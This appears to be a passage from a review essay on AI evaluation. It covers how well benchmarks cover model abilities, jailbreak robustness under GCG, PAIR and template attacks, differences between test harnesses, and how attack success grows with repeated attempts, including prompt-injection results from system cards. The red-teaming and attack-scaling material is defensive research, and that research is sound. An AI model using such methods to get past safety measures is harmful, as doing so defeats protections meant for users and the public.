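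Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) go further in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. They use one language model, the "scientist", to generate tasks for another and write instructions for scoring them. The scientist keeps an archive of past tasks and uses it to propose something new each time. The method generated thousands of tasks, which Lu and colleagues grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness, and human reviewers mostly agreed with the automated scoring. It doesn't reduce the number of test items needed, since its purpose is to create them. It can reveal surprising failures on simple tasks, but its range depends on which tasks the scientist can propose and judge.

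### The coverage argument

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), independent researcher Jason Wang gives a mathematical argument that a few total scores leave most of a model's ability profile unknown. Wang compares a benchmark score to an X-ray, which flattens a solid body into a picture. Just as a ball and a disc can cast the same round shadow, two models with different abilities can get the same scores.

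Wang begins by counting how many different things a set of k benchmarks measures. A statistician can replace the k scores with k uncorrelated combinations of them, each with its own variance λ. The effective number of dimensions is

d = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

For a set of twelve benchmarks, d is 12 if they are all unrelated and 1 if they all rank models identically. For two benchmarks with correlation r, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + r²), so a pair with a correlation of 0.8 counts as 1.2 dimensions. Twelve well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics set GSM8K, had 2.1 effective dimensions across 295 models and 4.8 across the stronger half of those models.

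If models differ in D ways and a set of benchmarks with d effective dimensions points in random directions, the benchmarks should capture an average of d/D of the variation between models. With 4.8 effective dimensions and 20 real ones, that is 24 percent.

Wang then asks how much two models can differ in the part that the benchmarks do cover. Each benchmark measures the profile from one direction, and the gaps between directions are slow to close. With m benchmarks, the largest undetected difference shrinks in proportion to

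m^(−1/(d − 1))

Halving it takes 4 times as many benchmarks in three dimensions and 16 times as many in five. With 4.8 dimensions, a tester who has 12 benchmarks would need about 167.

### Testing the assumptions

The weakest part of the argument is D, the number of real dimensions, because nobody knows it. Wang's estimates range from 6 to 184. With 4.8 effective dimensions, the benchmarks would capture 80 percent of the variation if D is 6 but less than 3 percent if D is 184. The claim that most of the profile is hidden could therefore be true or false, depending on D.

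Benchmarks probably aren't chosen at random either. People build them to test abilities they care about, and a model that is good at one tends to be good at others. Benchmark scores partly predict untested abilities that follow the same pattern. Wang's calculation of how often the top two models would change places assumes that untested abilities are independent of tested ones, which seems unlikely given how strongly the tested ones are correlated with each other.

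The way the models were selected may partly explain the rise from 2.1 to 4.8 dimensions in the stronger half. A model can get into the top half if it is excellent at mathematics but only mediocre at knowledge questions, or the reverse. Choosing models by their average score therefore weakens the correlations between benchmarks, even if the benchmarks measure nothing new.

The formula for closing the gaps depends on the stronger assumption that a model's profile is a solid body whose shape can vary between the measured directions. If a profile is instead a list of abilities, and each score is a weighted sum of them, five independent benchmarks determine five visible abilities exactly, apart from noise, and only the directions that no benchmark covers remain hidden. Wang's own checks showed that weighted sums describe the twelve benchmarks well, and the calculation about the top two models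 also treats a profile as a list.

The paper's estimates of the blind spot can't be right. Wang assumes that all profiles lie within a ball of radius 7.3 for the twelve benchmarks, so no two can be more than 14.6 apart, but the reported blind spot is 27.6. The calculation uses the largest angle between any direction and its nearest benchmark. By Wang's definition this angle can't exceed 90 degrees, but the paper's values are between 108 and 120 degrees. The claim that the blind spot is 385 times the gap between the top two models depends on these figures.

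The estimated chance that the top two models would swap places has a similar problem. The abstract gives a range of 0.38 to 0.49 across six assumptions about hidden abilities, but an appendix that simulates six such assumptions gives rates from 0.00 to 0.78. Wang acknowledges there that the simulated rate is very sensitive to the assumption.

The best evidence in the paper comes from comparing model rankings and requires no geometry. Wang split the twelve benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times, and the top model differed between the groups in 92 percent of the splits. The top model changes easily when 148 models are closely matched, so this figure alone would not be very worrying. But Wang also compared the rankings from two fixed, non-overlapping sets of six benchmarks and reported a rank correlation of 0.25, which means the two sets put a pair of models in the same order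 only about 62 percent of the time. Anyone choosing between two similar models should therefore check which benchmarks a ranking used before trusting it. The models were mostly open ones from families such as Qwen, Llama and Yi, so the figure may differ for the newest commercial systems.

### When adaptive choice helps

According to Wang, choosing each test based on earlier results improves the map substantially only if the tester can see the results of individual questions and the model's abilities have sharp thresholds confined to small regions. An overall score of 60 percent doesn't show where the model fails, but individual results may show that it handles contracts of up to 30 pages and fails on longer ones. The tester can then focus the next questions around 30 pages. If performance declines gradually everywhere, there is no threshold to focus on, and evenly spread tests do about as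 well.

In five dimensions with sharp thresholds, halving the error would take 16 times as many tests if the tester fixes them in advance and 4 times as many if the tester chooses them based on earlier results. Wang gives only a sketch of a proof and no experiment on language models. The method in the sketch uses half the tests to find the thresholds, and some error remains in the regions around them. The sketch also leaves out noise, and Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS save questions by handling noise more efficiently. These methods work even when ability changes smoothly, because they skip questions that a model is nearly certain to pass or fail.

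A tester can also choose whole benchmarks one at a time. At each step, Wang's program adds the benchmark that contributes the most variation not covered by those already chosen. Seven of the twelve benchmarks covered 90 percent of the total variation. Two benchmarks chosen by the program ordered 85 percent of model pairs the same way as all twelve did, compared with 76 percent for two chosen at random. With seven benchmarks, the program and random choice both reached 89 percent. The method is therefore useful mainly to a tester who can run very few benchmarks, and it can't reveal an ability that none of the twelve measures.

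### Who chooses the axes

Critics of mapping object that the result depends on what testers choose to measure, and that testers measure only what somebody has thought of. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven domains where they expect AI to earn the most money soon, including chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent.

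The models' ranking depended on which domains were included. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6 percent. Safety filters had lowered both models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra came first when those three domains were excluded. Every model scored zero in law, so the tasks in that domain were too hard to show how the models compare.

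The writer Ramez Naam makes a related objection to METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He points out that tests that a program can score favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that make up much real work. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

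METR accepts much of this. It warns on its tracker that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, and it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The open-ended tasks in its November update partly address the criticism from Naam, who credits METR with working on the problem.

Mappers can also reply that a single score depends on the same choices but doesn't show them. Because GDPx reports its domains separately, a hospital can ignore chip design, and a reader can see that the top ranking depends on three domains. This is a convincing reason to prefer maps to averages, but it doesn't address the worry about what nobody thought to test.

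For that, mappers rely on searches such as the one by Lu and colleagues, and on looking for tests that existing benchmarks predict poorly. Wang tried the second approach with 27 categories of human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Categories that the existing benchmarks covered less well tended to change the rankings more when Wang added them, but the correlation was only 0.38 and could be due to chance (p = 0.053). Mappers also need results from a new test before they can use this method to judge whether the test was worth adding.

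## Whether results survive a change of attack or elicitation method

Results from one of EPAM's test applications didn't always carry over to another, and attack tests have the same problem. A tester usually has one or two attack families available, and a model that looks safer than its competitor under those may look less safe under a different one.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether results survive a change of attack. They used GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates to attack nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, drawing 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and they repeated every run with ten random seeds.

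### Counting the computation

Ten steps of one attack can take far more computation than ten steps of another. Success rates also don't reflect differences in effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one of which complies at once while the other resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100 percent if the attacker gets ten attempts. Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the computation needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want a similar measure for language models.

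They count floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. When a model reads or writes a text,

operations ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Each step of the template attack requires one answer from the target model and one reading by the judge. PAIR also runs an attacker model. GCG adds much more computation, because each step runs the target on 128 candidate suffixes and computes a gradient, which the team counts as three further runs. With a 100-token prompt and a 250-token answer, these 131 runs take about 50 times as much computation as generating the answer.

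A risk-compute curve has one point for each budget of steps. The horizontal position is the average computation spent per request up to that budget, and the vertical position is the share of requests broken by then. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests keep the average down. The compute to 50% risk is the horizontal position at the smallest budget that breaks at least half the requests. If ten steps, the maximum, aren't enough, the team records this value as infinite, though more steps might have been enough.

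The table gives the HarmBench results. Each entry is the ASR after ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in trillions of operations:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100% (59.3) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (9.2) |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52.4) |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference training | 52% (521.2) | 75% (79.9) | 67% (40.9) |
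| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 54% (503.6) | 79% (72.4) | 90% (25.7) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% (20.0) | 99% (15.5) | 99% (8.2) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% (173.7) | 97% (33.9) | 98% (13.4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (399.7) | 97% (38.9) | 94% (22.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% (not reached) | 98% (31.3) | 86% (21.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% (189.0) | 75% (44.8) | 83% (24.5) |

The measure is useful for comparing attacks on one model. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed more than 17 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the requests. It also succeeded on fewer requests in the end, so an attacker would have no reason to choose it over the templates.

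Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that because perfect robustness is out of reach, developers should aim to make attacks require more resources than they are worth. None of the models in the table comes close to that goal. On a single graphics card, GCG took about one to three minutes per request (3 to 10 hours for all 200), and the other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds.

### A reversal after safety training

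Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Whether that training helped depends on the attack. The attack success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent under PAIR and fell slightly, from 86 to 83 percent, under templates, but it rose from 36 to 67 percent under GCG. A tester who used only GCG would have concluded that safety training made the model much easier to break.

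Noise can't explain this, because the confidence intervals over ten seeds are at most 2 percentage points either way. The pattern also appeared on JailbreakBench, where the ASR rose from 28 to 63 percent under GCG, fell from 96 to 74 percent under PAIR and stayed at about 84 percent under templates. (The two benchmarks share some requests, so the second result isn't fully independent.)

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between training and attack. The developers trained SafeRL on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, and GCG's suffixes look nothing like those. This is plausible, but their version of GCG searched very little. It starts with a suffix of 20 identical tokens and replaces one per step, so in ten attempts it can change at most nine of them. Some of its successes may be due more to the odd-looking suffix, or to asking ten times, than to the gradient-guided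 replacements. A run that left the suffix unchanged would show how much the replacements contribute.

PAIR's success rates are probably too high compared with those of GCG and most of the templates, which keep the original request in the prompt. PAIR's attacker model can change the subject, and the judge can't detect this because it is given the latest prompt but not the original request. In one of the team's examples, PAIR began with a request about downloading pirated files and ended by asking how to share open-source software, and the judge still recorded a success.

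Testers who run several attacks on a model should report the share of requests that at least one attack breaks, because an attacker can try them all on the same request. Anyone who can run GCG has the model's weights and can also run PAIR and templates. The best single attack on the original model was PAIR, at 98 percent, and the best on SafeRL was templates, at 83 percent. The combined share is therefore between 98 and 100 percent for the original model. For SafeRL it could be anywhere from 83 to 100 percent, depending on whether the attacks break the same requests. Safety training gave some real protection if SafeRL's combined share is near 83 percent but almost none if it is near 100, so comparing only the best attack on each model can overstate how much the training helped.

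The benefit of safety training also varied with the subject of the request. Under templates, reaching 50% risk on SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. Measured instead by average risk gained per unit of compute, SafeRL was easier to exploit for cybercrime than the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think safety training data probably covers some harms much more thoroughly than others.

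### Rankings that held

Results were more consistent for the Tulu 3 models, which are successive training stages of one model. Its developers started with a base model trained only to predict text, then trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one was better, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Every attack worked on the base model. Of the three later versions, the one produced by supervised fine-tuning was the most robust to GCG, PAIR and template attacks on both benchmarks.

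This matters to developers because they normally release the last version. Template attacks succeeded against the final Tulu 3 model 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent two stages earlier. Tulu 3's developers had also seen safety decline in the later stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues blame preference data with few adversarial examples and the practice of rewarding correct answers, which may discourage refusing. They ran no experiment to separate these causes.

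The other models mostly kept their order too. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, 28 have the same order by ASR under all three attacks, two are tied under PAIR, and six reverse when the attack changes. Five of the six reversals involve Qwen3-4B, which did well under GCG and badly under the other two attacks. The rank correlations between attacks are about 0.71 for GCG and PAIR, 0.89 for PAIR and templates, and 0.92 for GCG and templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues report correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the two benchmarks with the attack held constant, so the choice of attack affected the ranking more than the choice of requests did.

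Model rankings were more consistent across attacks than pass/fail results. If a regulator required an attack success rate below 50 percent, Qwen3-4B would pass easily under GCG and fail badly under PAIR. In Franco's tests of Claude models, Fable 5 similarly ranked safest under both tree search and persuasion, but only persuasion clearly separated the other two models.

Results from nine small models are limited evidence about the systems most people use, which are far larger and often have filters in front of them. A single 8-billion-parameter model judged every answer, so if it misjudged answers to one kind of attack, that error could look like a difference between attacks.

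### Model size and the cost of judging

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether larger models are harder to break. From the 0.5-billion-parameter to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose by a factor of 20 under GCG but only 2.8 under template attacks. They conclude that size protects strongly against GCG but little against attacks that use little compute. On JailbreakBench, the increases were nearly the same.

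Most of that contrast probably comes from how computation is counted. GCG uses nearly all its computation to run the target model, so a target 15 times larger requires about 15 times as much computation per step, even if it is no more robust. The template attack uses much of its computation to run the judge, and that amount doesn't depend on the target's size.

The judge must account for most of the 8.2 trillion operations in the table, because writing ten answers of 320 tokens takes the smallest Qwen model only about 3.2 trillion. The judge can't have read the 1,800 to 2,200 tokens that Ehghaghi and colleagues state, since a single reading of that length would take at least 29 trillion operations. They cut requests and answers short before judging, so the real texts were probably much shorter. Without the judge, the same number of template attempts, with answers of the same length, would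 take about 15 times as many operations on the larger model.

The attack success rate fell from 99 percent on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 73 percent on the largest under GCG, and from 99 to 94 percent under templates. Size helped more against GCG, but by much less than a comparison of 20 with 2.8 suggests.

### Harmless rewording

Harmless rewording is the mildest change a tester can make, but scores still move.

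Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on multiple-choice benchmarks. They introduced typos and spacing errors, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added irrelevant context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. For each kind of change, they took the version that hurt a model most and averaged the loss over six benchmarks. Four of the models show the range, in percentage points:

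| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 was the most stable of all eight models under padding and the least stable under paraphrase, so which model is least sensitive to wording depends on the kind of rewording. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which many testers use to save money, and it might do better with more. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step helped only slightly, cutting its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points in a test with three kinds of word-level error.

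A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because it counts even one swap between two closely matched models. After a change such as splitting words, the rank correlation with the original order was still about 0.9. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order more, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

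A second study, *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger effects. It tested eight open models on 1,500 problems in mathematics and general knowledge, each reworded about 20 times. A problem counted as solved in the worst case if the model answered the original and every rewording correctly, and in the best case if the model answered at least one version correctly. The gap between worst-case and best-case scores averaged 74.7 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-4 model solved 93.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, 38.2 percent in the worst case and 99.2 percent in the best.

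These figures are compatible with those of Romanou and colleagues, who compared average scores under one change at a time. A model that must answer correctly under all 20 rewordings has 20 chances to fail. If each rewording independently made 4.4 percent of Phi-4's correct answers wrong, only 41 percent of those answers would stay correct under all 20, which would produce the reported fall. Someone who asks a question once should expect a loss closer to the smaller figure.

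Phi-4 was more stable than the weaker Mistral 7B, measured by the share of correct answers each lost. In the worst case, Phi-4 lost 59 percent of its correct answers on the school problems, while Mistral 7B, which started with a score of 48.4 percent, lost 94 percent. Thakur and colleagues also say that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose more points than they gain, but a model with a high score has more points to lose.

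Some rewordings may have changed the problem. Thakur and colleagues used language models to write the rewordings, check them and grade the answers, and no person verified that the checks worked. When a different model did the checking and grading, the share of problems that a model stopped solving after rewording fell from 45.9 to 36.2 percent. The most damaging change, splitting a problem into a series of small questions, eliminated 48.9 percent of correct answers. In the abridged example they print, the questions are about the thickness of some books but include no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the full version also left out the measurements.

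Romanou and colleagues checked their changes more carefully. Three people labelled samples of the changes most likely to damage a question, and a language model judged samples of every kind of change. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, the question kept all the information needed. A loss of several points from typos is therefore a safer estimate of sensitivity to wording than a gap of 75 points.

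### One model, two harnesses

Capability scores can depend just as much on the elicitation method. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by acting. Using fewer actions relative to human players earns a higher score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

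The two harnesses differ in what they retain from the model's earlier work. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons:

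| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

How much reasoning improves the score depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum reasoning adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

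OpenAI had argued for the second method in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When its reasoning was kept and its history condensed, it scored 38.3 percent and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that benchmark scores depend on these settings as well as on the model, and that testers should use the settings its customers use, since it also trains its models with them.

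ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, deciding for itself what to write down, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached that level.

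OpenAI is right that 62.7 percent understates what Astra can do. ARC Prize obtained the 99.9 percent itself, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims. Anyone deciding whether a model could do something dangerous should use the higher figure. It is less clear which harness is fairer for comparing companies. The Standard harness treats all models alike, but it may handicap those whose training relied on retained reasoning. The adapter removes that handicap, but it also passes along reasoning that the tester can't read, and another company's features might help its models more or less.

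Comparing scores from the two harnesses is clearly wrong, and it happened at Astra's launch. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9 percent for Astra next to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, but only Astra's score came from the new harness. OpenAI states in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings. TNW repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage before it noticed the problem. With the Standard harness for both, Astra's lead over Sol is 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, and Astra also leads Opus 5 under the Standard harness. But OpenAI's table gives no score for Opus 5 with Anthropic's own memory features, so buyers can't tell from it how far apart the two models would be when each runs as its developer intended.

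## How the budget changes the result

The budget determines how many attempts are made and how long each can last, while the attack method or harness determines what happens within an attempt. Two models that look equally safe after one attempt can differ greatly in how safe they look after a hundred.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a forbidden request succeeds, which is 1 minus the pass probability. If attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

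chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1 percent, ten attempts give a 9.6 percent chance of success and 500 attempts give 99.3 percent.

ASR@N, the attack success rate when the attacker may make N attempts per request, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over all requests in the test. It depends on how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between requests as well as on the average p. In an invented example, every request to model C has a p of 1 percent. For model D, p is 50 percent on 2 percent of requests and zero on the rest.

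| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Model D | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A tester who tries each request once can't distinguish these models, however many requests the test contains. Retrying the successful requests would distinguish them quickly, because a request that worked once on D works again half the time, but only one time in a hundred on C.

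Among all models with the same ASR@1, one like C has the highest ASR@N. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ flattens as p rises, so making some requests easier and others harder, with the same average p, lowers the average chance of success. For independent attempts, this gives an upper limit:

ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@1)ᴺ

The highest success rate that Jain, Hartmann and Li measured within 15 rounds was 19.0 percent. That is above this limit, so their attacker probably learned something from the replies of at least one model.

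### Attempt counts in system cards

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports prompt injection tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The card gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. The numbers in brackets are how many scenarios the attacker would break, on average, with 200 independent attempts at each if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

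| Model | Coding, success per attempt | Coding, scenarios broken | Computer use, success per attempt | Computer use, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (27) | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (9) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (24) | 0.82% | 4 of 14 (11) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 (19) | 2.25% | 4 of 14 (14) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 (40) | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (14) |

Every count is far below the number in brackets, so all four models are more like D than C. The most extreme case is Opus 5 in computer use, where about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these were in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate works out to about 7.5 percent. Fixing that one weakness would have brought the overall measured rate to zero.

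A setting can also be safer by one measure and less safe by the other. When Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting in the computer-use test, the share of successful attempts rose from 6.21 to 7.14 percent, but the number of broken scenarios fell from nine to seven. With only 14 scenarios, this may be chance.

Anthropic calls the 200-attempt test deliberately permissive. The attacker practised on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection with each retry. These differences are a reasonable objection to treating ASR@200 as a forecast of real attacks, but they matter less for comparing models, since all four faced the same 200 attempts.

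The card also covers a benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks, which Gray Swan and its partners collected from a public competition. Raising the number of attempts from 1 to 15 increased the success rate from 0.2 to 2.0 percent on Opus 5 and from 3.1 to 20.0 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, Sol's rate would have reached 38 percent after 15 attempts.

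Earlier cards used 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for an older model on another Gray Swan benchmark: 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63 percent at a hundred. A buyer who saw only the first figure might have thought the model fairly safe.

Many buyers see only one figure. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers, including Anthropic's May 2026 card, and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection in its GPT-5.5 card, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini.

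### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Measuring ASR@1000 directly on 159 requests takes 159,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate it from a tenth as many. They assume that the values of p for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

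p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a p close to zero.

The growth of ASR@N follows from a convenient property of this family. If j attempts at a request have all failed, the updated distribution of its p is again a Beta, with β + j in place of β. The failures are evidence that the request is one of the harder ones. The next attempt therefore fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j), and multiplying these probabilities gives the share of requests that remain unbroken after N attempts:

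unbroken share = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor equals 1 − α/(α + β + j). For large j, its logarithm is close to −α/j, and the sum of these terms grows like −α ln N. The unbroken share therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which gives the growth law

ASR@N ≈ 1 − c × N^(−α)

The constant c is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α), which is 0.1 when α is 1 and about 0.4 when α is 0.4. A small α therefore means that extra attempts help the attacker slowly. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage, but their formulas agree with this reading.)

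To make a prediction, they proceed as follows:

1. They make n attempts at every request and count the successes for each.
2. They find the α and β that make these counts most likely.
3. They start from the measured ASR@n and extend it with the growth law, using 1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 40 percent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16 percent should remain after 1,000.

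Treating each request's observed success rate as its true p would be simpler, but it would count a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a true p of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1 percent chance of none in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods with three attacks, two judges and two target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Their predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors they list average 1.66.) The largest error was 6.05 points. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Increasing the attempts per request from 50 to 200 cut the average error from 2.3 to 1.3 points.

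They also worked backwards to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95 percent of the requests. In three examples, the estimates from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts, because their success rates grow at different speeds. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals did worse at one attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Scrambling had overtaken the suffixes by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 92.6 percent of the requests, compared with 75.2 percent for the suffixes.

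When some requests can't be broken at all, the method eventually predicts too high an ASR. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR approaches 100 percent as attempts increase, whereas model D's ASR stops at 2 percent. Both models in the tests were easy to break. In every combination, 1,000 attempts were enough to break at least 72 percent of requests. A system on which most requests still fail after hundreds of attempts would be a much harder test of the method.

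The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that this limitation matters in practice. A Beta distribution that matches the attack success rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85 percent at 100, far above the reported 63 percent. The gap may arise because some scenarios in that benchmark resist every attack, or because the attempts were not independent. This check is cruder than the full method, which uses the counts for every request, but it is a reason not to rely on extrapolation from summary figures alone.

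The growth rate can also change with the attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success grew slowly, as a power of the number of samples, without an adversarial injection in the prompt, but could grow exponentially with one. Success also grows exponentially on model C, where no request has a p near zero, so a strong injection may work partly by making the most resistant requests a little less resistant. A tester who estimates α with a weak attack shouldn't use it to predict the results of a strong one.

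### Repeated draws and repeated verdicts

All these formulas assume that N attempts are N different attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their experiment broke this assumption. One of their attacks put each request into a fixed template, so the prompt never changed, and they ran the target model at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They had therefore repeated the same attempt a hundred times, apart from small numerical effects of processing requests in batches. Reading the replies didn't reveal the mistake, because each was a genuine reply from the model. They raised the temperature to 1.0 and ran the whole experiment again.

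As a check, they recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by N, and taking the median over requests. After the repair, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. A low value is only a warning, because a filter that blocks an attack properly will return the same refusal every time.

Models can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, and how often this happens depends on the model. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The replies were identical 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testers therefore need to check each model for varying replies instead of relying on the temperature setting to prevent them.

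A defence can also give the attacker new chances with each attempt. SAGE, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, instructs the target model to assess a request before answering it. The model generates this assessment by sampling, so the same prompt may fail one time and pass the next. They compared SAGE with a separate classifier that screens each request, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

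| Defence | Share of attempts stopped | Attempts not stopped (of 10,000) | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | about 20 | 12 |
| Separate classifier | 95.6% | about 440 | 10 |

SAGE is a much better defence than the classifier when measured by the average attempt, but against someone who can try a hundred times, it is no better and may be slightly worse. The few attempts that got past SAGE were spread over many requests, as on model C, while those that got past the classifier were concentrated on a few requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step, although they didn't measure how much delay this would add or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

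An attack that works once may not work again. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 random variants of a prompt, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed, but the successful variant is no better than the others and will probably fail when the attacker sends it again. This matters to someone who wants to reuse or sell the prompt and to a developer trying to reproduce the attack, but not to someone who needs only a single answer.

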